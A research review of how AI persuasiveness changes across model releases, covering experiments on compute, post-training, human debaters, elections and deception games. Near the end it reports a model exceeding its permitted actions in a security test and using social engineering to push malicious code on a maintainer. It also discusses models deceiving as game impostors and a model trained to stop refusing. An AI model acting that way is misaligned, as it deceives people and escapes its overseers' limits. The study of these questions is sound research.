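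In at least five of the eight cases, the version of the study in the table appeared after a newer model in the same line came out. The version of Bai and colleagues' paper that Chen and colleagues cite appeared two years after GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues' article came out more than a year after GPT-4 Turbo, and Goldstein and colleagues' article at least nine months after GPT-4. Journal dates can overstate how long readers waited, since the same results may have appeared earlier in a preprint.

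No change in publishing can remove the delay for studies of whether persuasion lasts, because researchers have to wait before asking people again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the others. A model is at least ten months old by the time of a ten-month follow-up, so evidence about lasting effects will always come from older models than evidence about immediate effects.

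## Whether newer models are more persuasive than older ones

Publication delays matter only if models released in the meantime are noticeably more or less persuasive. Newer models are usually at least as persuasive as older ones, but their gains are uneven and don't follow version numbers. Among OpenAI's models, persuasiveness increased more between two versions that were both called GPT-4o than it had between GPT-3.5 and the earlier GPT-4o.

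### Single messages

In 2024, Anthropic compared generations of its Claude models. People rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading a model's argument for it, and the change measured how persuasive the argument was. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, cite the results as evidence that advances in technical capability make models more persuasive. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that larger models are more persuasive. Comparing generations cannot separate the two explanations, because a new generation may differ in size, training data and post-training at once.

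The 24-model study of single messages, published in *PNAS* in March 2025, tested the effect of model size more directly. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. According to a summary by Bocconi University, nearly 26,000 Americans took part, and a message of about 200 words moved them by 5.77 points on average. The larger models' small advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent, grammatical and on topic.

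This explains why a newer model might add little to a leaflet or a social media post. It is less relevant to conversations, where a model has to answer objections and can argue at far greater length than 200 words.

### Compute and post-training in conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations in three experiments, with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals.

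The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its main training run. They then fitted a straight line:

persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Across all the models without special training in persuasion, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

That estimate mixes the effects of size and post-training, because companies post-train their models in different ways. To separate them, the researchers took open models of many sizes and post-trained them all on the same 100,000 example conversations. Among these models b, the gain in persuasion for each tenfold increase in compute, was 1.83 points, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.25. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved people by 1.24 points. The largest, a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters and about 5,000 times the compute,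 moved them by 8.70. Since 5,000 times is about 3.7 tenfold increases, the line predicts a gap of 6.8 points, close to the actual 7.5. A curve that allowed for diminishing returns did not predict the results significantly better than the straight line.

Among models post-trained by their own developers, the slope (b) was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The interval includes both zero and 1.59, so size may still affect these models. But the slope was significantly lower than among the models with identical post-training. The compute figures for GPT and Grok models are outside estimates, and errors in them could hide a real relationship.

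Post-training alone can change how persuasive a model is. In the experiments, Qwen1.5-72B moved people by 6.26 points with the researchers' post-training and by 8.68 points with its developer's, though both versions came from the same main training run. The 2.4-point gap is larger than the line predicts for a tenfold increase in compute.

techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists among the institute's findings that the persuasiveness of AI models "is increasing with scale". The 2025 experiments support this well for models with the same post-training. It is a poor guide for someone trying to guess which of two commercial chatbots is more persuasive.

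Another study found a closer link between capability and persuasiveness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI had models argue with people about nine controversial topics. More capable models persuaded more people, and advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did best. Some weaker models pushed people further towards the view they already held.

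The two findings are compatible if the Shanghai experiment covered a wide range of ability. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects ranged from about 1 point for the weakest model to nearly 12 for the strongest, and differences in compute explain much of that range. The developers' own models all scored between about 8 and 12, where differences in post-training can easily outweigh differences in size. Studies of new releases usually compare models within that narrower range.

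### Two versions of GPT-4o

The same experiments can be used to compare several OpenAI models and xAI's Grok-3. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure how far chance typically moves an estimate. Doubling one gives roughly the 95% margin of error. Where a row has several results, they come from separate experiments.

| Model | Estimated training compute (GPT-3.5 = 1) | Persuasive effect, in points |
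|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 8.45 (0.62) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 15 | 8.43 (0.26); 8.45 (0.63); 8.62 (0.41) |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 15 | 11.76 (0.43) |
| GPT-4.5 | 81 | 11.42 (0.69); 10.50 (0.43) |
| Grok-3 | 180 | 9.05 (0.58) |

The August version of GPT-4o took part in all three experiments, and its results differed by less than 0.2 points. The larger differences in the table are therefore unlikely to come from changes in the participants or the procedure.

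GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were equally persuasive in the experiment that included both. The margin of error is up to 1.7 points, so GPT-4o could have been slightly better, but about 15 times as much compute produced no visible gain. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, released less than eight months later, was 3.15 points more persuasive than the August version. Hackenburg and colleagues usually cite a gap of 3.50 points, which also includes conversations where a second model chose the most promising replies. Both gaps are many times larger than their standard errors.

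New generations can also be more persuasive. GPT-4.5 beat the August version of GPT-4o by about 3 points in one experiment and 2 in another. But the March version of GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 by 1.26 points, although GPT-4.5 had probably used more than five times as much compute and had come out only a month earlier. A researcher who updated a study by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 could have ended up with a more or less persuasive model, depending on which version of GPT-4o the study had used.

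A model can change this much under the same name because its developer can redo the post-training without repeating the main training run, then release the result as an update to the same product. The updated model may write longer answers, cite more evidence or agree with users more readily.

The number of factual claims seems to have mattered here. When the researchers told the March version to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The August version's number of claims rose much less, and the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions was largest under this prompt. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims independently of everything else, so OpenAI may also have changed something else that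 made the March version more persuasive.

Post-training can also make an old model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9 by having a second model select its replies. This made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. The same technique added only 0.63 points on average to models from OpenAI and xAI, perhaps because their candidate replies varied less.

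Training a model directly on examples of persuasion has had mixed results. Hackenburg and colleagues trained Llama models on about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations and found no significant gain. Dalmiere and colleagues found a gain of 0.30 standard deviations when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments, but they had first trained it on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests. If the earlier training made the model less persuasive, some of the gain may only have reversed that loss.

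Dalmiere and colleagues also found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with most of the research on GPT-4. Their experiment had 835 participants in five groups of about 167. At that size, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or about 5 points if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect nearly as large as the average in the 24-model study.

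### Two rounds of testing with Grok 4 in both

In a more recent comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 12,988 people in August 2025 and tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The chatbots argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees state residents pay, or that the US government should not raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. The main outcome was the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, compared with a group that mostly watched an unrelated video. An effect of 20 points means this share was 20 percentage points higher, so the results aren't comparable with those of the other experiments, which used average ratings.

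The second round, added in November to cover newer models, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and, again, Grok 4 with 6,157 people. This time the chatbots argued both sides of each issue, but always against the participant's existing view.

Claude had the largest overall effect in both rounds. In November, the average effects across issues and sides were 18.7 points for Claude, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. These rankings compare companies and don't show whether each company's newer model was more persuasive than its older one. The participants and the design also changed between August and November, so the results of the two rounds aren't directly comparable.

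Grok 4 offers a way around this problem. It can serve as an anchor model, an older model that researchers keep in each new round so that they can compare the rounds. If Claude improved, its lead over Grok 4 should have grown:

gain = (new model − Grok 4 in November) − (old model − Grok 4 in August)

Two combinations of issue and side appear in both rounds: arguing for the lower college fees and arguing against the higher minimum wage. On college fees, Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of 22.4 points in August and Grok 4 had 18.8. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 31.4 and Grok 4 had 19.1. Claude's gain was therefore:

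(31.4 − 19.1) − (22.4 − 18.8) = 12.3 − 3.6 = 8.7 points

The four estimates have standard errors of 2.3, 2.2, 1.4 and 1.3. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is:

√(2.3² + 2.2² + 1.4² + 1.3²) ≈ 3.7 points

The same calculation for the other models and the other issue gives these gains, with standard errors in brackets:

| Older and newer model | College fees | Minimum wage | Average |
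|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +8.7 (3.7) | +2.8 (2.7) | +5.8 (2.3) |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | +3.2 (3.7) | +4.8 (2.7) | +4.0 (2.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 | +4.0 (3.6) | +1.8 (2.7) | +2.9 (2.3) |

All six gains are positive, but only Claude's gain on college fees is clearly larger than its margin of error. Claude's average gain over the two issues is statistically significant, but GPT's and Gemini's are not. The average gain for all three companies is 4.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. The companies' models therefore probably became more persuasive relative to Grok 4 in the three months between the rounds, but the true gain could be anywhere from less than 1 point to nearly 8.

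The standard errors are probably a little too large, because the models in each round share a comparison group, so some of the chance error cancels out. If the standard error on GPT's minimum-wage gain were a tenth smaller, that gain would be significant too. But with six comparisons, there is a fair chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

The evidence is weaker when the outcome is people's average position on a five-point scale instead of the share who took the chatbot's side. On this scale, Claude's average gain is 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.06. GPT and Gemini gain 0.05 and 0.07 points, with similar standard errors, and Gemini's gain on the minimum wage disappears.

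The change in participants is a more serious problem. In August, some participants already agreed with the chatbot, so they could not be won over, whereas in November all of them initially disagreed. Having more people who could be won over could increase a better persuader's lead even if the model had not improved.

The change in participants should have affected the minimum-wage results less. Average support for the higher wage in August was about 4.15 out of 5, so most participants already disagreed with a chatbot that argued against it. On college fees, the average was 2.83, close to the middle of the scale. Claude gained much less on the minimum wage than on college fees, which suggests that part of the 8.7 points may come from the change in participants.

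However, the minimum-wage gains depend heavily on the comparison with Grok 4, the anchor, whose effect on that issue fell from 12.7 points in August to 10.2 in November. Without that comparison, Claude's effect rose by only 0.3 points, GPT's rose by 2.3 and Gemini's fell by 0.7. If Grok's effect fell because the November audience was harder to persuade, the anchor correctly adjusts for it. If it fell by chance, or because xAI had changed the model without announcing it, the anchor makes all three competitors look more persuasive than they were. A second anchor would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

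The three pairs of models also differ in how closely the older and newer models match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly succeeded Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a lighter model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing it with Gemini 3 may reflect a move to a stronger class of model as well as a new generation. Even so, Gemini has the smallest estimated gain.

For GPT, the answer also depends on the prompt. On college fees, GPT's lead over Grok 4 grew by 0.14 on the five-point scale with a plain instruction to persuade, but its position relative to Grok 4 worsened by 0.11 with the facts-and-evidence prompt. Neither change is significant, as each has a standard error of 0.11. GPT-4.1 had already done worse with the facts-and-evidence prompt in August, scoring 12.7 points compared with 17.1 across the two issues. A laboratory that always used this prompt might see no progress from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

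### Does general capability explain the gains?

Chen and colleagues rely mainly on their comparison with campaign advertisements to attribute an increase in persuasiveness to general capability. The anchor calculation gives some independent support for an increase but doesn't show that general capability caused it.

If general capability were the main cause, the models with the largest jumps in capability should show the largest gains in persuasion. The researchers quote an analysis that called Gemini 3 the biggest advance in more than half a year, yet Gemini gained the least relative to Grok 4. This is not strong evidence against capability being the main cause, because the differences between the three companies' gains are well within the margin of error. With only three pairs of models, the experiment could not have strongly supported that explanation either.

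The conversations suggest a different explanation for at least one result. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations from the second round for their use of ten persuasive strategies. GPT-5 with the plain prompt, the most persuasive combination, was exceptionally likely to urge people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a representative. Of the ten strategies, this one was most strongly associated with a change of view. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association.

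A habit of urging people to act seems more likely to come from post-training than from greater knowledge. But the researchers did not assign the strategies at random, so the strategy may not be what changed people's views. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person already seems convinced. The finding also seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which more facts went with more persuasion. Perhaps newer models already offer enough facts without being told to, so additional ones no longer help.

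### Why pooling old studies doesn't settle it

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies that compared different models with human persuaders. The studies provided 12 results: five for GPT-3 models, four for GPT-4 models and three for Claude 3 models. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between these families.

The study was unlikely to detect a difference between the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families because its estimate was too imprecise. Relative to human persuaders, the GPT-3 family scored 0.06 standard deviations below the GPT-4 family, with a 95% interval from 0.25 below to 0.12 above. On a 100-point scale where individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, that interval runs from about 6 points worse to 3 points better for GPT-3 models. A drop of just over 3 points, the size of the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, would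 fall well within it.

Differences between the studies also make it hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. All five GPT-3 results came from single messages, and all three Claude results came from conversations. Only the GPT-4 family had both, with two results of each kind. If Claude models had done better than GPT-3 models, a direct comparison could not have shown whether the model or the format was the reason.

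The researchers tried to adjust for this with a statistical model that included the model family, the format and the subject. The adjustment reversed the result, making GPT-3 models significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 models. But the statistical model estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may have fitted chance variation. Each result also measures a model against human persuaders, so a strong model can look weak because the humans it was compared with were more persuasive.

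Sources can even disagree about which older model a study tested. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* lists the earlier study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues as a test of Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Chen and colleagues describe it as a test of Claude 3.5. The meta-analysis groups both models in the same family, so the discrepancy doesn't affect its results, but it would matter to anyone measuring progress from one release to the next.

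### Newer models in 2026

Research from 2026 includes later models but does not always show progress between generations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five competing models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B) rather than successive generations from one company. In one condition, Claude's persuasion rate was 20.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, but even this gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The standard errors were mostly between 7 and 8 points, so a single comparison would need a gap of about 15 points to reach significance even without the correction. The study could not reliably detect differences as small as those between the two GPT-4o versions.

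*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compares model generations, but only through their writing. The researchers used automated tools to score texts by GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for persuasiveness, subjectivity and positive or negative sentiment. The scores differed in size between the models but followed a similar pattern across the kinds of prompt.

That is a reason to expect similar results from a single written explanation, but only a weak reason to expect them from a conversation, where the results depend a lot on how the model responds to objections.

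## How the comparison with human persuaders has changed

Many studies compare AI persuaders with people instead of with other models. Between 2023 and 2026, the results went from AI roughly matching ordinary writers to AI clearly beating champion debaters. Newer models explain only part of this change. Researchers also switched from written messages to live conversation, found better prompts and recruited stronger human opponents.

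### From ordinary writers to campaign advertisements

The earliest studies compared short texts. Bai and colleagues found that messages by GPT-3 models changed attitudes on subjects such as smoking and gun control about as much as messages by people did. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that readers found the AI's messages more factual and logical, less angry and less reliant on storytelling. According to Linch, Anthropic's 2024 test of written arguments also found Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as people.

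AI first outperformed human persuaders in live exchanges. Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate ordinary people, and when it had personal information about its opponents, its odds of increasing their agreement were 81.7% higher than a human debater's. Personal information may matter less than this suggests, since Simon notes that tailoring arguments to the individual added little in the larger 2025 experiments with 19 models.

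One objection to such comparisons was that the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid the most persuasive people a £10 bonus, twice the standard fee. Participants took a ten-question quiz while a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, steered them towards one of two answers. The researchers chose at random whether the partner should argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

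Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than people did, both towards right answers, which raised their earnings, and towards wrong ones, which lowered them. But quiz takers had at most three minutes per question, and each side had to send at least two messages, which favours a partner that writes instantly. A 2026 revision of the paper has a more qualified title, *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*.

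Researchers next compared AI with campaign advertisements. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues tested a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris on potential Trump voters. Its effect was about four times that of a typical advertisement, according to the aggregator Particle News. The chatbot must have used a model older than GPT-4.5, the newest in their article, which came out three months after the election. Yet Claude 3.5, from the same period, did no better than advertisements in the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and others. Models of similar age could outperform advertisements or only match them, depending on the experiment.

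| Study | AI model | Compared with | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-3 models | Ordinary writers | Single messages | About equal |
| Anthropic (2024) | Claude 3 | Human-written arguments | Single messages | About equal |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ordinary people | Live debate | AI ahead when it had personal data |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid laypeople | Live chat during a quiz | AI ahead |
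| Chen, Kalla and others (2025) | Claude 3.5 | Campaign advertisements | Live conversation | About equal |
| Lin and colleagues | Several, up to GPT-4.5 | Typical advertisements | Live conversation | AI ahead |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) | Six, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 | Laypeople, debaters and canvassers | Live conversation | AI ahead |

### The 2026 contest with experts

In 2021, a system built for debating could not match professional debaters. Five years later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well general-purpose models and experts persuaded 6,923 people, using four experiments and 18,978 conversations.

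The first three experiments measured how much a text conversation changed people's ratings of one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

The researchers gave the human side considerable help. They found the best laypeople through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

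| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Even the best individual, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9 in the first two experiments.

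That average combines six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best. The published lead understates the best model's lead because the average includes models that were already old when the experiments began.

**Coaching the debaters.** For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment.)

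In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of 1.7.

This fits the explanation by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that AI is more persuasive because it gives more facts. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

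The coaching figures suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. If 1.6 extra claims were an increase of 54%, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better. The limits also changed the length, speed and content of replies together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Some of the speed gap came from the experiment's rules. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster than they were.

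In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors. Claude increased the average donation by 17.2 pence relative to the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence.

The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence is better established, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. The firm's own donors, by comparison, gave an average of £36.50 each.

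By the follow-up survey in September 2026, the effects on attitudes had decayed substantially for both AI and human persuaders. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. In the 2024 study of conspiracy theories, by contrast, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

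### How much of the change came from better models

Live conversation, the facts-and-evidence prompt and the newer version of GPT-4o each added about 2 to 3 points in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Improvements in the models therefore probably mattered no more than improvements in how they were used.

The choice of human comparison group also mattered. The debaters moved people 3.6 points more than the random laypeople did, a larger difference than any of the three gains. A model that moved people by 6 points would be clearly more persuasive than the laypeople but less persuasive than the debaters.

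AI may have caught up with experts well before anyone tested it. In the 2025 experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by about 8.5 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters in the later contest. Even a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, at about 6 points, scored higher than the random laypeople. The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of experiments covered different policies. But if it is roughly right, GPT-4o was already about as persuasive as champion debaters nearly two years before the contest with them was published. The progression in the literature from writers to laypeople to experts would then partly reflect the order in which researchers ran the tests.

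AI seems to need its speed to beat experts in a text conversation, but not to beat ordinary people. The slowed-down AI had about the same effect as the coached debaters, 9.7 points, which was about twice the 4.7 points for random laypeople.

### Why a laboratory lead may not change elections

Tadepalli argues that AI is not changing opinions outside experiments, as it should be by now if it is this persuasive. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had won over many late deciders, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

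Tadepalli finds equally little effect from foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Most of this evidence, such as that on advertisements made with AI, doesn't concern conversation, and a four-point polling error can have many causes. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text undecided voters, Wisconsin Public Radio reported, and Taylor won. Neither her win nor the Republicans' losses prove much about AI's influence. Age is also a problem for the evidence on propaganda, because OpenAI's first report dates from 2024.

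Chatbots that text voters are a closer match for the experiments. Here the main difficulty is getting people to talk at all:

- One campaign told reporters that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, according to Tadepalli, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.
- In July 2026, NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* gave a higher response rate of 5–10%, with 10–20% of those people going on to exchange ten or more texts.
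- One firm told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every hundred texts.
- Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a news feature in *Science*.

These sources count different things, but all of them suggest that most people never start the kind of conversation that experiments measure.

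It may be too early to expect visible results. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026 it had signed up about half of the 100 or more it wanted for the midterms. Even a very effective tool could not move national results at that scale. Slow adoption doesn't show that the tool is ineffective, since people in the industry told NPR they also worry about chatbots giving false information in a candidate's name and about the public's reaction.

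Another reply concerns whether people will dismiss arguments once they know a machine wrote them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues consider the possibility that people will learn to do so, but note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. In Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

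People may be less willing to change their minds about abortion than about exercise. The experiment also began with everyone already in the conversation, so it counters the concern that people will resist an AI's arguments but doesn't show whether they would ignore its messages.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to show them truthfully that something is in their interest. A very capable AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever is using the AI, which would give people a reason to pay attention. Nobody has yet tested this prediction about future systems against the response rates that campaigns report.

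Tadepalli also limits the sceptical argument to the direct exchange of information and opinions in politics and on social media. The argument does not cover, for example, an AI that controls what a platform recommends to its users.

### What limited reach means for older results

At real response rates, a newer model adds little if reach is the main limit. At a 1.7% response rate, replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (an 8.62-point shift) with the March 2025 version (11.76 points) would raise the average shift across all voters contacted from 0.15 to 0.20 points. At 5%, the low end of NPR's range, even the older version would produce an average shift of 0.43 points.

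A better model can't easily raise the response rate. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone replies. But a better model can keep people talking for longer and persuade more of those who stay.

Switching to the newer version of GPT-4o may still be worthwhile for the campaign. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If the newer version persuaded 36% more people for the same money, as its higher score implies, a cost of $75 would fall to about $55. An old test result could therefore be a poor guide to what a campaign can get for its budget, even if it is a reasonable guide to AI's total effect on an election.

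Some comparisons with human persuaders go out of date faster than others. GPT-3 and Claude 3 were about as persuasive as human writers, but those results reveal little about what current models can do in conversation. AI's lead over experts in text conversations should last longer, because people don't improve with each model release and eight hours of coaching barely helped them. That lead could still disappear in practice if a developer trained its next model to refuse to persuade.

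## Deception, honesty and refusal across model releases

More capable models tend to be better at deceiving opponents in games, but how readily they mislead people can rise or fall sharply from one release to the next. GPT-5.1 refused nearly all requests to argue for violent crimes, whereas GPT-4o had accepted most of them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepted almost all such requests, up from about a third for its predecessor.

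### Deceiving and detecting in games

A deception game tests how well one player misleads and how well another detects the deception. In one game from the UK's AI Security Institute, a "detective" must guess a fact that a "target" may lie about. A model could improve in one role but not the other.

Gausen reports that AI systems were superhuman at extracting secrets in the institute's social deduction games with 16,000 people. A system can do this by pretending to be a person, but it can also do it without lying, by asking good questions and noticing evasive answers. Gausen gives the result for AI systems as a group, so it doesn't show whether newer models did better than older ones.

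*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared 18 models in a text version of a popular video game. Five "crewmates" carry out tasks while two "impostors" pretend to do the same and secretly kill the crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote to eliminate a suspect. Language models played all seven roles and received only the rules, without examples of deception or suggestions for how to deceive.

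Each model received one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. An impostor's expected chance of winning is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

R_i is the impostor's rating and R_c is the average rating of the crewmates. If the ratings are equal, the impostor has a 50% chance of winning. An impostor rated 200 points above the crewmates should win about 76% of the time. After each game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. This impostor would gain about 8 points for a win and lose about 24 for a loss.

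After 2,054 games, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models. As crewmates, smaller models and those without reasoning did about as well as the frontier models. In 400 separate games between Llama 3.3 and the much smaller Phi-4, Llama 3.3 won more often as an impostor and Phi-4 won more often as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress at the frontier improves deception more than detection.

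Their evidence is stronger on how well models win the game than on how well they lie. An impostor also has to decide where to go and when to kill, and 77% of the actions the researchers analysed were not speech, so a reasoning model may win because it plans better. The models also played against other models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people.

The ratings can go out of date. The 18 models were the most popular on the OpenRouter service in April 2025, and each rating depends on the other players. If better detectors joined, an impostor would lose more often even if it lied as well as before. A new round would therefore need to include some of the old models as anchors.

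Outside the game, larger models seem to be better at detecting lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on lies told by open-source models. Larger models generally did better, though not at every increase in size. Training a model to detect lies helped little when the lies were unlike those it had trained on, and larger models without this training often did better than the trained ones.

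Some of the evidence on how well AI detects human lies comes from an old model. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes 12 studies that all used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight model. Google has since released 2.0, 2.5 and 3 versions. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about people's feelings towards their friends. In interviews about cheating, where people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

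The model did so badly partly because it judged more than three-quarters of those interviewees to be lying. Suppose 10 out of 100 people have cheated, and a model accuses 80, including all 10 cheats. It is right about the 10 cheats and the 20 people it didn't accuse, so its accuracy is 30%. A successor that simply accused fewer people would score much higher without being any better at telling liars from honest people.

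Researchers can also look for deception in a model's internal activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read this activity in Phi-4. The probes usually scored above 95% at separating deceptive from honest play, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. But each probe is specific to one model, so researchers have to train a new one for each successor.

Games show little about whether a model will deceive anyone when the rules don't reward it. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its permitted actions to solve a cybersecurity challenge during the institute's testing in summer 2026. Among other things, the model used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A single incident can't establish how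 often this happens, but it is evidence that a model can use manipulation to pursue an unrelated goal.

### Requests to argue for harmful acts

FAR.AI tests willingness more systematically. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The researchers told each model to argue for a statement in a conversation with a simulated user who started out sceptical. GPT-4o played the user and judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Because no people took part, the researchers could include topics that would be unethical to test on volunteers.

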